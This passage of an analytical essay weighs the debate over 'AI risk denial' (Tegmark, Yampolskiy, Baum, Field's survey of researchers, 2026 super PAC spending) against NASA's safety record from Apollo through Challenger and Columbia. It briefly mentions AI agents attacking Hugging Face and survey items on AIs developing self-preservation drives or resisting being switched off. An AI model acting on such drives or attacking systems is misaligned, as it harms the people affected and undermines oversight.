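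The comparison also assumes what critics dispute. Astronomers can see an asteroid and measure its orbit, whereas the AI researchers in the survey Tegmark cites gave opinions about a machine nobody has built. The film's scientists have a workable plan, while Tegmark admits that he and his colleagues have "failed to develop a trustworthy plan".

Tegmark does better when he answers the objections. He tells people who think intelligence can exist only in brains that intelligence is information processing, which silicon can do as well as carbon. He then invites them to predict publicly which tasks AI will never manage. The challenge is fair because their predictions can turn out to be wrong, as Steven Pinker's guesses about language models did.

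He is also more generous about motives than his title suggests. He finds "superintelligence denial" even among experts on AI safety, and quotes the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it. But he attributes that explanation to "a cynic" and concedes that most safety researchers also get money from big technology companies, directly or through charities. He adds more innocent explanations, such as the difficulty of imagining exponential change. These are all attempts to explain why sceptics are wrong, so they are useful only after someone has shown that the sceptics are wrong.

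### Who counts as a denier

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, says he first used the term "AI risk denier" in 2015. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sorts the objections to worrying about AI into six classes:

- **Priorities:** superintelligence is too far away, or something else matters more.
- **Technical:** superintelligence is impossible, or people can always turn it off.
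- **AI safety:** nobody can do useful safety work yet, or nobody can ever make AI safe.
- **Ethical:** a superintelligence would be kind, or smarter beings deserve to win.
- **Biased:** safety researchers don't write code, or most AI researchers aren't worried.
- **Miscellaneous:** regulation will prevent the problem, for example.

The list is useful because different objections need different answers. Yampolskiy answers people who would simply turn a dangerous AI off by arguing that computer viruses are a feeble kind of hostile AI, and nobody can simply turn those off. Some of his other replies are weaker. He answers people who think superintelligence is almost certainly impossible by arguing that even the tiniest probability counts when multiplied by the infinite value of the universe. Pinker mocked this same reasoning with his joke about killer gerbils.

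Yampolskiy defines AI risk denial as denial, dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk". His evidence for the consensus is mainly open letters and agreement within the AI safety community, which people tend to join because they are already worried. When critics claim that most AI researchers aren't worried, he replies that this misrepresents the researchers and that scientific facts aren't decided by vote, though the second reply would also mean that his own consensus can't settle the matter.

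He also sorts the sceptics into non-experts, experts in the wrong field, professional doubters, people who haven't read the literature, people who have met only weak versions of the arguments, and people with a bias or a conflict of interest. He calls them smart and ethical, but his list has no category for someone who knows the best arguments and rejects them. He thinks a smart person could hardly study the best literature and remain unconvinced. On that view, no sceptic's disagreement can count against the literature, which is very close to the closed-mindedness critics mean when they compare the advocates to a religion.

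In one passage Yampolskiy reserves "denialism" for people who deny the risks of existing systems, and accepts "skepticism" for doubts about superintelligence, since the evidence there is weaker. By that standard the term would be fair for someone who insisted, after the attack on Hugging Face, that AI agents can't do any harm, but not for Pinker, who takes cyberattacks and poorly constrained agents seriously. But Yampolskiy doesn't keep to the distinction. He compares AI risk denialism to denialism in history, healthcare and biology, and so likens computer scientists who doubt superintelligence to some very disreputable people.

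A longer survey he co-wrote, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), has a similar problem. It classifies objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes that every objection is mistaken before discussing any of them. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy hope to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but later rightly admit that they can't in good faith comment on whether a sceptic has an ulterior motive, so they should have dropped that aim.

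The critics have often used worse language. The insults Yampolskiy collected from them include "paranoid", "AI weenies" and "quasi-sociopathic". Neither these insults nor "denier" has any bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

### Manufactured doubt

Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, made a more careful version of the charge in his 2018 paper *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims at understanding, from politicised scepticism, which aims at something else, such as avoiding regulation. A company can persuade officials and the public that the science is unsettled and then argue that regulation would be premature, usually without having to prove that its product is safe. Tobacco companies did this from the 1950s, and others later did the same for fossil fuels and industrial chemicals.

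Baum did not claim that AI companies were already doing this. In 2018 he found no advertising campaigns and few personal attacks, only hints, such as academics playing down superintelligence to protect their field's reputation and funding. He speculated that Pinker might be defending a story about human progress, but acknowledged that Pinker's motives were undocumented. His main prediction was that if superintelligence became profitable and regulation threatened the profits, companies would have a strong motive to spread doubt. He thought they would be good at it, because many of the relevant experts work for them and the uncertainty is hard to resolve. He also acknowledged that the sceptics might be right.

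Industry money did arrive through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums) that began work in August 2025. HR NEWS (2026) reports in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* that the network says it raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its backers included Marc Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who with his wife gave $25 million. Yildirim (2026) writes in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that the network campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter rules for AI or limits on data centres.

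The best-known target was Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who had written an AI regulation bill and was running for Congress. Leading the Future put $8 million towards his defeat in the Democratic primary that June, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Leading the Future's founders took their model from the cryptocurrency industry, which built a huge fund to punish candidates who favour regulation and reward allies in both parties. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays a finding that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog alleges breaks the disclosure rules.

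This supports the part of Baum's prediction about an industry spending heavily to protect itself from regulation, but not the part about spreading doubt. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* describes a dispute over whether federal AI rules should override state laws, and NDTV Profit's account mentions no advertisements claiming that AI is safe or that the science is unsettled. A critic quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* accuses the network of trying to "intimidate" lawmakers. That charge is serious, but it differs from spreading doubt, because a frightened lawmaker can believe the warnings about AI and still vote against a safety bill.

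The industry's money went to both sides. Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million on the midterms, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Sledge reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with it on condition that none of the money went on elections. Any attempt to reassure the public failed, as two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll expected AI to do society more harm than good. Brockman had already cancelled a second $25 million donation. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* quotes his message to staff, in which he complained that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company".

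Baum partly saw another difficulty with his theory. He noted that a company might instead express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise how green they are. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* likewise treats the warnings as political work. But if companies act from self-interest both when they dismiss the danger and when they warn of it, their public statements no longer reveal much about their motives.

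Better evidence would be proof that a company knew the truth and denied it. Baum's example is ExxonMobil, whose scientists confirmed climate science while its publicity campaigns cast doubt on it. The AI equivalent would be an internal report of a danger that the company publicly dismissed. Neither Baum nor Yampolskiy offers such a report, and election filings couldn't provide one.

Personal attacks may have become more common since 2018. In May 2026 the writer Robert Wright published an essay, listed in Shapira's programme notes, that accuses the pro-AI lobby of smearing Bernie Sanders, Tegmark and another advocate as Chinese stooges. If he is right, this is another feature of the tobacco pattern, but it still isn't a campaign to cast doubt on the science.

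Baum's proposed remedies also carry some risk. *October Newsletter* describes his companion paper on stopping "superintelligence misinformation" before it spreads, because false beliefs are hard to correct afterwards. Its suggestions, as Yampolskiy summarises them, include reputational penalties and legal requirements. Such measures might suit a settled question, but Baum himself wrote in 2018 that there was no scientific consensus on superintelligence. Penalising people for being wrong about an open question would mostly discourage them from discussing it.

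### Unfamiliarity with the arguments

Some advocates think sceptics are uninformed. Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and sceptic who attends conferences on AI risk, describes believers who made his doubts seem like a failure of imagination or technical understanding in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025). Still, he writes that the AI risk community "is not full of cynics and frauds".

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that tested the idea. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers. He asked how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements. They then read one of four short passages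 and rated the statements again. Three of the passages warned about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

The table gives some of the answers from before the reading. The averages run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agree, all groups | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
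| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

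Many of the experts didn't know the safety terms. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence, the advocates' reply to Pinker about domination, or knew only the name. Only 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, which Field's abstract misreports as the share who had heard of it. Experts who knew the safety terms were also less likely to think people could always turn off a misbehaving AI. Among those who knew "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent thought so, against 41 per cent of the rest.

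Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it, but his evidence is thin. He calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, although the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23. Squaring that gives about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

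The survey also can't show which way the cause runs. Reading about AI safety may make people worried, but worried people are also more likely to read about it and to take jobs in it. Similarly, people who know astrological terms probably believe in astrology more often than people who don't, but this doesn't show that astronomers reject it because they have read too little about it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) nevertheless cites the survey as showing that experts disagree partly because they have had different exposure to the arguments.

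Someone who doesn't know a term may still know the argument. Most of the sample barely knew the name "instrumental convergence", yet 51 per cent agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation, one of the idea's main predictions. Academics and industry staff were close to the safety researchers on that statement, although they knew the vocabulary much less well.

The reading was a more direct test, because it gave people an argument and measured whether their opinions changed. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Field suggests that people may be defensive and find it hard to change their minds. They may also have found the passages unconvincing. One participant complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". But a passage that takes less than five minutes to read is a weak test of a literature,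 and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

Field is open about most of the survey's limits. About one in ten people responded, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to do so. There were at most about ten safety researchers, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that also paid for the study. The survey also doesn't show that critics would change their minds if they considered the case for concern. Still, it shows that many people who build AI don't know the safety field's basic terms, so a critic's standing in machine learning is a poor guide to whether he has considered that case.

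### When a motive is evidence

People on both sides spend a lot of time on each other's motives. Sometimes that is reasonable. If a company's engineer reports that secret tests found a model safe, outsiders can't repeat the tests and have to decide how far to trust the engineer. The value of the assurance depends on this ratio:

*P*(assurance | model is safe) / *P*(assurance | model is dangerous)

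An engineer who would lose his job for reporting a danger might say that a model is safe whether or not it is. His assurance would then give outsiders almost no evidence that the model is safe or that it is dangerous.

If people can check an argument, they can judge it by whether its premises are true and its conclusion follows, regardless of the arguer's salary. A motive may be a good reason to look harder for a mistake or omitted evidence, but someone still has to find it.

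Yampolskiy quotes an argument that Yann LeCun made while working for Facebook. Like Pinker, LeCun reasoned that engineers needn't give AI the drive for power that evolution gave people. He argued that only engineers who were both extremely talented and extremely careless would build a robot that destroyed everything in its path to fetch a coffee. Facebook stood to gain if lawmakers believed him, but anyone can examine the argument without knowing who paid him. OpenAI's talented engineers failed to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which weakens LeCun's argument regardless of who employed him. His salary would matter if he had asked people to trust unpublished results from Facebook.

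The same test applies to Field. The ERA Fellowship, which supports AI safety researchers, paid for his survey, and the finding that sceptics haven't studied AI safety is convenient for the fellowship. But readers can see the weak correlation and the low response rate in his paper, and these would matter just as much if Facebook had paid for the work. His funding matters more for the choices that readers have to take on trust. For instance, he had Claude extract objections from 42 interviews with AI researchers, then chose nine and reworded them as his survey statements. Someone with the opposite sympathies might have chosen differently, so a sceptic has good reason to repeat the survey.

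## How the Apollo programme handled danger

Max Tegmark claims that careful planning made Apollo 11 succeed. NASA's large written record of how it tried to keep its astronauts alive supports part of that claim. NASA was very good at finding parts that might break, but much worse at finding some other kinds of danger.

### Targets for safety

NASA's *Apollo Reliability and Quality Assurance Program Quarterly Status Report* (1965) gives the goals for a crewed Moon landing as a 0.90 chance of mission success and a 0.999 chance of bringing the crew home alive. The second is higher because a crew can survive a failed mission by turning back.

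An anecdote in *Perils of space* traces the 0.999 to a meeting in the early 1960s. Walt Williams, the director of Project Mercury, wanted the risk of an astronaut's death to be one in a million, a target the engineers in the room knew they could not meet. Robert Gilruth, who ran NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston, suggested "three nines" instead. The story may be embellished, but the 1965 report does contain Gilruth's figure.

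NASA and its contractors then divided the mission goal among the three rocket stages, the instrument unit that guided the rocket, the command and service module, and the lunar module. By July 1965 the contracts allowed for these reliabilities, in that order:

0.9071 × 0.9155 × 0.9414 × 0.992 × 0.9638 × 0.987 ≈ 0.74

The mission needs all six to work, so their figures have to be multiplied. NASA put the result at 0.73 for mission success and 0.96 for crew safety. These were targets rather than predictions, but if every contractor delivered exactly the reliability in its contract, more than a quarter of the missions would fail and crews would die 40 times as often as NASA's goal allowed.

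### Failure lists and backups

Apollo engineers used failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways each component can fail and what happens as a result. A valve, for example, can stick open, stick shut or leak, and each failure may have a different effect on the engine that the valve feeds.

*Apollo Spacecraft Reliability Program Control*, by J. H. Levine, who was chief of the reliability branch in Houston, describes the rule for the spacecraft that "no single failure shall mean loss of crew". No single failure was supposed to force the crew to abandon the mission either. Every possible failure listed needed a response, which might be a new design, a test, a quality check or all three. About 500 people at NASA and the main contractors worked on the reliability of the spacecraft alone.

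A single-point failure is a part whose failure alone would lose the mission. Before the uncrewed test flight Apollo-Saturn 201, NASA had the contractors list the ten most critical single-point failures in each stage and module. Half of them involved propulsion, and half of those involved valves. According to NASA's later account, engineers repeatedly reviewed the design and removed or reduced each potential failure point, within limits of time, cost and weight.

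Apollo's engineers couldn't remove every danger. The lunar module had only one engine to lift the astronauts off the Moon, and if it had failed they would have died there. Its designers made it as simple as they could, with no pumps and with propellants that ignite on contact with each other. The engine worked after all six landings.

Elsewhere the usual answer was redundancy, which means having a second way to do the same job. Some round numbers show why it is worth the weight. Suppose a spacecraft has 1,000 essential parts, each 99.99 per cent reliable, and that they fail independently of one another. The chance that they all work is

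0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

So parts that fail once in 10,000 missions make a spacecraft that fails almost once in ten.

If every part has an equally reliable backup, a job goes undone only when both parts fail, which has a probability of 0.0001², or one in 100 million. The chance that all 1,000 jobs get done rises to about 0.99999, and the spacecraft fails about once in 100,000 missions.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that a part and its backup fail independently. Suppose that in one case out of ten, whatever breaks a part also breaks its backup, perhaps because both came from the same bad batch or sat next to the same fire. Each pair then fails about once in 100,000 missions, and the whole spacecraft about once in 100. The backups still prevent roughly nine in ten failures, but an engineer who assumed independence has underestimated the danger a thousandfold.

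A fault that disables a system is less likely to disable its backup if the backup is of a different kind. *Trends in Human Spaceflight*, a NASA survey, describes Mercury, Gemini and Apollo as relying heavily on such "dissimilar redundancy" and on margins of strength that engineers had demonstrated in tests.

### Ground tests and the first uncrewed flights

Calculations like these are only as accurate as the figures for the parts, which engineers get largely by testing. Scott Simpkinson explains in *Testing to Ensure Mission Success* that testing is necessary because designs are imperfect and materials often don't behave as designers expect, though in theory a well-designed machine wouldn't need it.

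By June 1965 the tests had found many faults, including a structural beam that failed under load in one rocket stage, welds that gave way in another stage's hydrogen tank, and mounting brackets that broke when engineers shook them. NASA also recorded that tests of individual components for Apollo-Saturn 201 were about 30 per cent behind schedule, which increased the risk to the mission, and that its system for reporting failures was inadequate. Levine describes a policy of not flying a spacecraft with unresolved failures or problems, and schedule delays put pressure on such a policy.

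Apollo-Saturn 201 flew without a crew in February 1966 and lost its reaction control system, the small thrusters that steer a spacecraft. NASA (2018) includes the flight in its list of lessons for future designers, under the heading "Hazard analysis is critical". The next item is a fire in April 1966 during a test of Apollo's environmental control system, which supplied the cabin's oxygen.

### The Apollo 1 fire

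On 27 January 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in their spacecraft, on top of a rocket in Florida, when they reported a fire. They died before anyone could get them out.

The cabin was full of pure oxygen. In space this was sensible, because astronauts can breathe pure oxygen at about a third of normal air pressure, which allows a lighter cabin and simpler equipment. But on the ground NASA kept the oxygen slightly above normal air pressure, so the cabin held more than five times as much oxygen as it would have if filled with ordinary air. Materials that smoulder in air can burn fiercely in those conditions. The hatch opened inwards, so the pressure also held it shut.

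Engineers knew that things burn faster in oxygen, and the test fire nine months earlier should have reminded them. But Mercury and Gemini astronauts had sat on the launch pad in pure oxygen without a fire, and NASA did not class the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket had no fuel in it. Harry Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* reports that the review board found many kinds of combustible material near possible ignition sources, and that nobody had identified the severe fire hazard this created.

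FMEA is not well suited to finding a hazard like that. An engineer using it might note that a worn wire could short-circuit and disable an instrument, and then add a backup instrument. The danger came from the combination of the wire, the nylon next to it, the oxygen around both and the hatch that wouldn't open, and only the wire had to fail. According to New Space Economy, the board concluded that the Apollo team had worked on the difficult problems of space travel and neglected more ordinary questions of crew safety.

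After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA stopped crewed flights for 20 months. It fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, added nitrogen to the cabin's atmosphere on the launch pad, and replaced much of the flammable material. *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the spacecraft, describes three new bodies outside the normal working structure: a Senior Flammability Board, a Materials Selection Review Board and a Crew Safety Review Board. Late in 1967 Robert Gilruth, director of the Manned Spacecraft Center, led a group to the manufacturer to discuss whether the coaxial cable in the command module could burn. Congress set up an independent Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to review safety across NASA.

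Jones thinks the culture changed too, and that after the fire a working engineer could challenge a design at any time. The safety work behind Apollo 11 therefore came partly from foresight and partly in response to the three deaths in the fire.

### Step by step to the Moon

NASA launched the new Saturn V rocket twice without a crew, in November 1967 and April 1968, and tested an uncrewed lunar module in between. Each crewed mission then added something new. Apollo 7 tested the command module in Earth orbit in October 1968, and Apollo 8 took one round the Moon that December. Apollo 9 tested the lunar module in Earth orbit, and Apollo 10 flew it to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface without landing. By July 1969, the main step left for Apollo 11 was the landing.

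The sequence of flights was cautious, but NASA was still willing to take risks. On the second Saturn V flight, two engines shut down early and another failed to restart in space. After engineers traced the faults and tested their repairs on the ground, NASA sent three men to the Moon on the next Saturn V.

Apollo 13, in April 1970, shows both the weakness and the strength of backups. The service module had two main oxygen tanks. During ground tests, excessive voltage had welded shut the safety switches on a heater in one tank, and the heat later damaged the insulation on the wires inside. In flight the wires short-circuited and the tank exploded, damaging the other tank. Because the two tanks weren't independent, the second gave much less protection than multiplying their separate chances of failure would suggest. The crew survived by using a very different kind of backup, the lunar module,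 as a lifeboat.

### The quarantine

NASA also prepared for a disaster that would have reached far beyond the crew. Kent Carter's *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (2001) recounts that in 1962 the astronomer Carl Sagan warned of a remote possibility that astronauts would bring back organisms that could destroy life on Earth.

Nobody had any evidence of life on the Moon, and *Defending against hypothetical moon life during Apollo 11* notes that nobody thought it especially likely. The fear of lunar organisms rested on an analogy with measles and smallpox, which had killed millions when explorers carried them to people who had no immunity. An organism that barely survived on the Moon might flourish on Earth, where conditions were warm and wet.

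In July 1964 federal officials and scientists met for two days to discuss the threat from lunar organisms. They agreed that no procedure could remove every organism from a returning spacecraft, and decided to assume that if lunar organisms could infect the Earth, they would. The astronauts would therefore have to spend at least three weeks in isolation, while scientists exposed plants, animals and tissue samples to ground-up Moon rock. If the scientists found something dangerous, the quarantine would contain it until someone developed a vaccine.

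NASA built the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston to protect the Moon rocks from contamination and contain any germs they carried. It cost roughly $135 million in 2020 dollars to build and equip. Geologists wanted the air pressure higher inside than outside, so that any leak would blow outwards and keep the rocks clean, but biologists wanted it lower, so that a leak would draw air in and keep germs from escaping. The biologists got their way, which infuriated the geologists.

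The laboratory did badly in rehearsal. In December 1968 an inspection team found 140 deficiencies. The following February a filter let mock contaminants out into the car park. In a simulation in March, containment failed in every laboratory in the building and all the mice died.

John Hodge, who led the inspectors, suggested testing the finished building with the bacterium that causes Q fever, because it is tough, spreads through the air and can infect a person with fewer than ten cells. NASA's managers protested, and the committee that oversaw the quarantine advised against it, since an escape could have made thousands of people ill. The decision was reasonable, but it meant that NASA never tested the building with the sort of organism it most needed to contain.

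The worst gap in the quarantine was at sea. NASA originally planned to keep the capsule sealed from when it entered the atmosphere until it was aboard an aircraft carrier. But it decided that a sealed capsule might suffocate or drown the astronauts, so it vented the cabin air on the way down and had them climb out in the Pacific. To compensate, the astronauts vacuumed the cabin and put on isolation suits before leaving. The suits apparently leaked, because the astronauts found salt water inside.

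Sagan and the biologist Cyrus Levinthal had noticed another flaw. The quarantine was meant to contain lunar germs, but NASA would break it in a medical emergency, so an astronaut who became seriously ill from such a germ would go straight to a hospital.

NASA was choosing between a definite danger to three men and a remote danger to everybody. Someone who thought lunar life almost impossible could defend the choice. NASA's public claim that it was taking "all precautions" is harder to defend because, according to *The Apollo moon landing was real, but NASA's quarantine procedure was not*, NASA knew the protocol was probably inadequate.

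The leaks continued after the Moon rocks reached Houston. A photo technician, Terry Slezak, picked up a film magazine and saw that his hand was black with Moon dust. He and the five other men in the room had to strip, wash in disinfectant and join the astronauts in quarantine. Over the next two weeks, gloves on the sealed cabinets tore, a bag of samples leaked, a drain overflowed, and a steriliser sprayed four people with contaminated liquid. Nineteen people were in quarantine by 6 August, including the crew and support staff, and NASA concealed most of them from the public.

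The crew went home on 10 August. The most striking result of the biological tests was that plants grew faster in Moon dust. Silicon Canals reports that by Apollo 15, NASA had seen enough negative results to stop quarantining astronauts.

The historian Dagomar Degroot (2023), in *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes*, contrasts these failures with NASA's assurances to policymakers and an anxious public. He writes that any microorganisms the astronauts brought back "would likely have escaped" (quoted in CTV News, *We're lucky that the moon had no dangerous microorganisms*), and that the protocol "looked like a success only because it was not needed" (quoted in IFLScience, *After returning from the Moon, the Apollo 11 crew quarantined*).

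The number of breaches supports his argument, and so does the decision to open the capsule at sea, which would have let any organisms escape before they reached even a perfect laboratory. He can't show that an escaped organism would have survived or harmed anyone, because no such organism existed.

Even a positive result might have been hard to interpret. Apollo 12 brought back the camera of a robotic lander that had spent more than two years on the Moon, and scientists found a common human bacterium inside. They concluded that it had travelled from Earth and survived. But laboratory procedures were so lax that the scientists may have contaminated the camera themselves.

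### The estimate NASA threw away

The best-known number from Apollo's safety work, and the hardest to verify, is a "less than 5 percent" chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes it from Haggai Cohen, who was NASA's deputy chief engineer in the Apollo years. Cohen recalled that NASA had hired General Electric to do a full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which calculates the chance of an accident from the chances of the events that lead to it, and that this was the result. NASA's administrator thought that publishing such numbers could do "irreparable harm" and ended the work. After that, Cohen said, NASA "studiously stayed away" from numerical risk assessment.

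This account is one man's memory, about two decades later. The article doesn't give the study's date or method. General Electric did have a large Apollo contract, with more than 500 people at Daytona Beach in Florida, where Cohen placed the study. But *Command Modules and Program Changes* describes their job there as building equipment to check the rockets before launch. Jones takes the figure from the same article, so he doesn't confirm it. He also quotes a similar estimate from a book by the engineer Eberhardt Rechtin, that NASA would lose 30 astronauts before it brought three back.

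An analyst who is slightly too cautious about every part of a machine can easily get a result like General Electric's, because the small errors compound into an estimate that is far too pessimistic about the whole. A machine with 1,000 essential parts works about 90 per cent of the time if each part is 99.99 per cent reliable, but less than 5 per cent of the time if each is 99.7 per cent reliable. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) think this happened in some of the Apollo calculations, which they say greatly overestimated the risk because they used conservative figures for the subsystems.

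NASA tried to land astronauts on the Moon seven times and succeeded six times. If each attempt had the 5 per cent chance of success that General Electric estimated, the odds against at least six successes would have been about ten million to one. General Electric may have studied an early design that engineers later improved, but its estimate can't be right for the spacecraft that flew.

Apollo's record doesn't show that NASA met its own goals. If each attempt had a 73 per cent chance of success, the figure implied by the 1965 contracts, the chance of at least six landings in seven was still about 40 per cent. If each crew had a 4 per cent chance of dying, the chance that all nine crews who flew to the Moon would return was about 69 per cent. The record is good enough to rule out the most pessimistic estimate, but much too short to confirm a risk of one in a thousand.

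Will Willoughby, Apollo's head of reliability and safety, had a more principled objection to numbers. "Statistics don't count for anything," he told IEEE Spectrum. He argued that a test shows only what happens under particular conditions, and real conditions may differ, so engineers should reduce risk through careful design. This is a fair reason not to trust any one number, but a rough calculation is still worth making because it can show which parts deserve the most care.

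NASA probably did not abandon numbers as completely as these memories suggest. It was still setting and comparing numerical targets in the summer of 1965. Levine lists numerical predictions among his staff's tasks, although he says Houston tried not to depend on them alone. But by the time NASA designed the space shuttle, FMEA had become its main way of looking for potential catastrophes.

### Challenger and the return of the numbers

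On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had burned through the O-rings, the rubber seals in a joint of one of the two solid-fuel boosters. Engineers had warned against launching because the morning was unusually cold.

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he writes that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure meant that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

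He compared this with the history of solid-fuel rockets, which had failed in 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Leaving out the early failures of new designs might bring the rate to 1 in 50, and great care with parts and inspection might bring it below 1 in 100. He thought 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach.

IEEE Spectrum traces the origin of the low risk estimates for the space shuttle. The United States required a risk study before any launch of nuclear material, and the shuttle was going to carry a plutonium-powered spacecraft. The first study found that between 1 in 34 and 1 in 59 solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically. The committee overseeing the study decided that the shuttle's boosters would be more reliable and told the analysts to assume a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, with 1 in 10,000 as an alternative. A later study for the Air Force found "no quantitative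 justification at all" for these figures and put the rate at around 1 in 100. In 1985 NASA's own analysts rated the kind of failure that later destroyed Challenger as "remote", which their table defined as 1 in 100,000. NASA's chief engineer said after the accident that such figures came from engineering judgment.

Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The chance of losing at least one shuttle by then was about 22 per cent on the engineers' estimate of the risk and about 1 in 4,000 on the managers'. One accident can't fix the rate precisely, but a loss by that point was almost 900 times more likely on the engineers' estimate. The 24 earlier successes were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe, since a shuttle with a 1 per cent risk per flight would get through 24 flights safely about 79 per cent of the time.

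Feynman's most damaging example concerned judgment rather than statistics. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded O-rings that were not supposed to erode. In one case the erosion had gone a third of the way to the depth at which a seal failed in an experiment, and officials called this a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared it to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. Nobody should call that a margin of safety, even though the bridge is still standing. Because officials didn't understand what caused the erosion, they had no reason to expect it to stop at a third the next time.

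He did not think everyone at NASA worked like this, and he praised the people who checked the shuttle's software. An independent group looked for mistakes as a customer would, and treated each one it found as very serious.

Jones blames the disaster on the decision to stop calculating risk during Apollo. He argues that without a number, the shuttle's designers didn't notice how much danger they were adding when they put the crew beside the rockets instead of above them and left out an escape system. This is plausibly part of the explanation, but the first study for the plutonium launch collected the right data, and the people in charge replaced its result with one they preferred. A risk assessment doesn't help if managers can overrule it without giving a reason. Money also mattered. Apollo had strong support in Congress, while the shuttle never had enough, and Feynman suspected that NASA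 might have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to keep the funds coming.

After Challenger, NASA began a risk management programme and trained engineers in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Benjamin Buchbinder, who ran the programme, told IEEE Spectrum that PRA's real value was in understanding a system and its weak points. A PRA can include human actions, the weather, and a single cause that disables several parts together, unlike a list of separate failures. A 1988 study for his group estimated a 1 in 78 chance of losing a shuttle between launch and the release of its cargo, with an uncertainty of a factor of two.

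The new numbers were not always reliable either. The New York Times (2005) reports that NASA's estimate of the risk changed sharply over the years. Some assessments from the 1990s put the chance of failure many times lower than NASA calculated after retiring the shuttle, partly because they left out human causes of accidents. In 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off during launch and damaged Columbia's wing, and the shuttle broke up on its way home. Foam had come off on earlier flights, and managers had grown used to it, as they had to the eroded seals. The shuttle flew 135 times before it was retired in 2011, and two of those flights, about 1 in 68, killed their crews.

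## What the Apollo comparison shows and does not show

Max Tegmark's Apollo comparison is most convincing about motive. The engineers who listed the ways to lose a spacecraft were trying to land one on the Moon. A person can warn that a technology might kill people and still want it to succeed, so critics can't infer from the warning that the speaker is a Luddite.

Apollo is also a good answer to the objection that AI has never caused a catastrophe. The lunar module's designers made its ascent engine as simple as they could, even though no crew had ever been stranded on the Moon. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price gives the general rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. A clean record is evidence of safety only in proportion to the number of times the accident could have happened, which is so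 far zero for a machine that outthinks its makers.

Neither point depends on anything particular to AI. To get from there to his recommendations, Tegmark needs facts that Apollo can't supply.

### What Apollo leaves open

Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* (2024) objects that imagining something terrible doesn't mean it will happen. NASA's history supports this. In the 1960s the agency prepared for exploding fuel, which was a real danger, and for germs from the Moon, which turned out not to exist. Knowing that NASA had thought hard about both would not have told anyone which danger was real. People learned that from chemistry and Moon rock, and they will have to study AI to learn whether an AI hazard is real.

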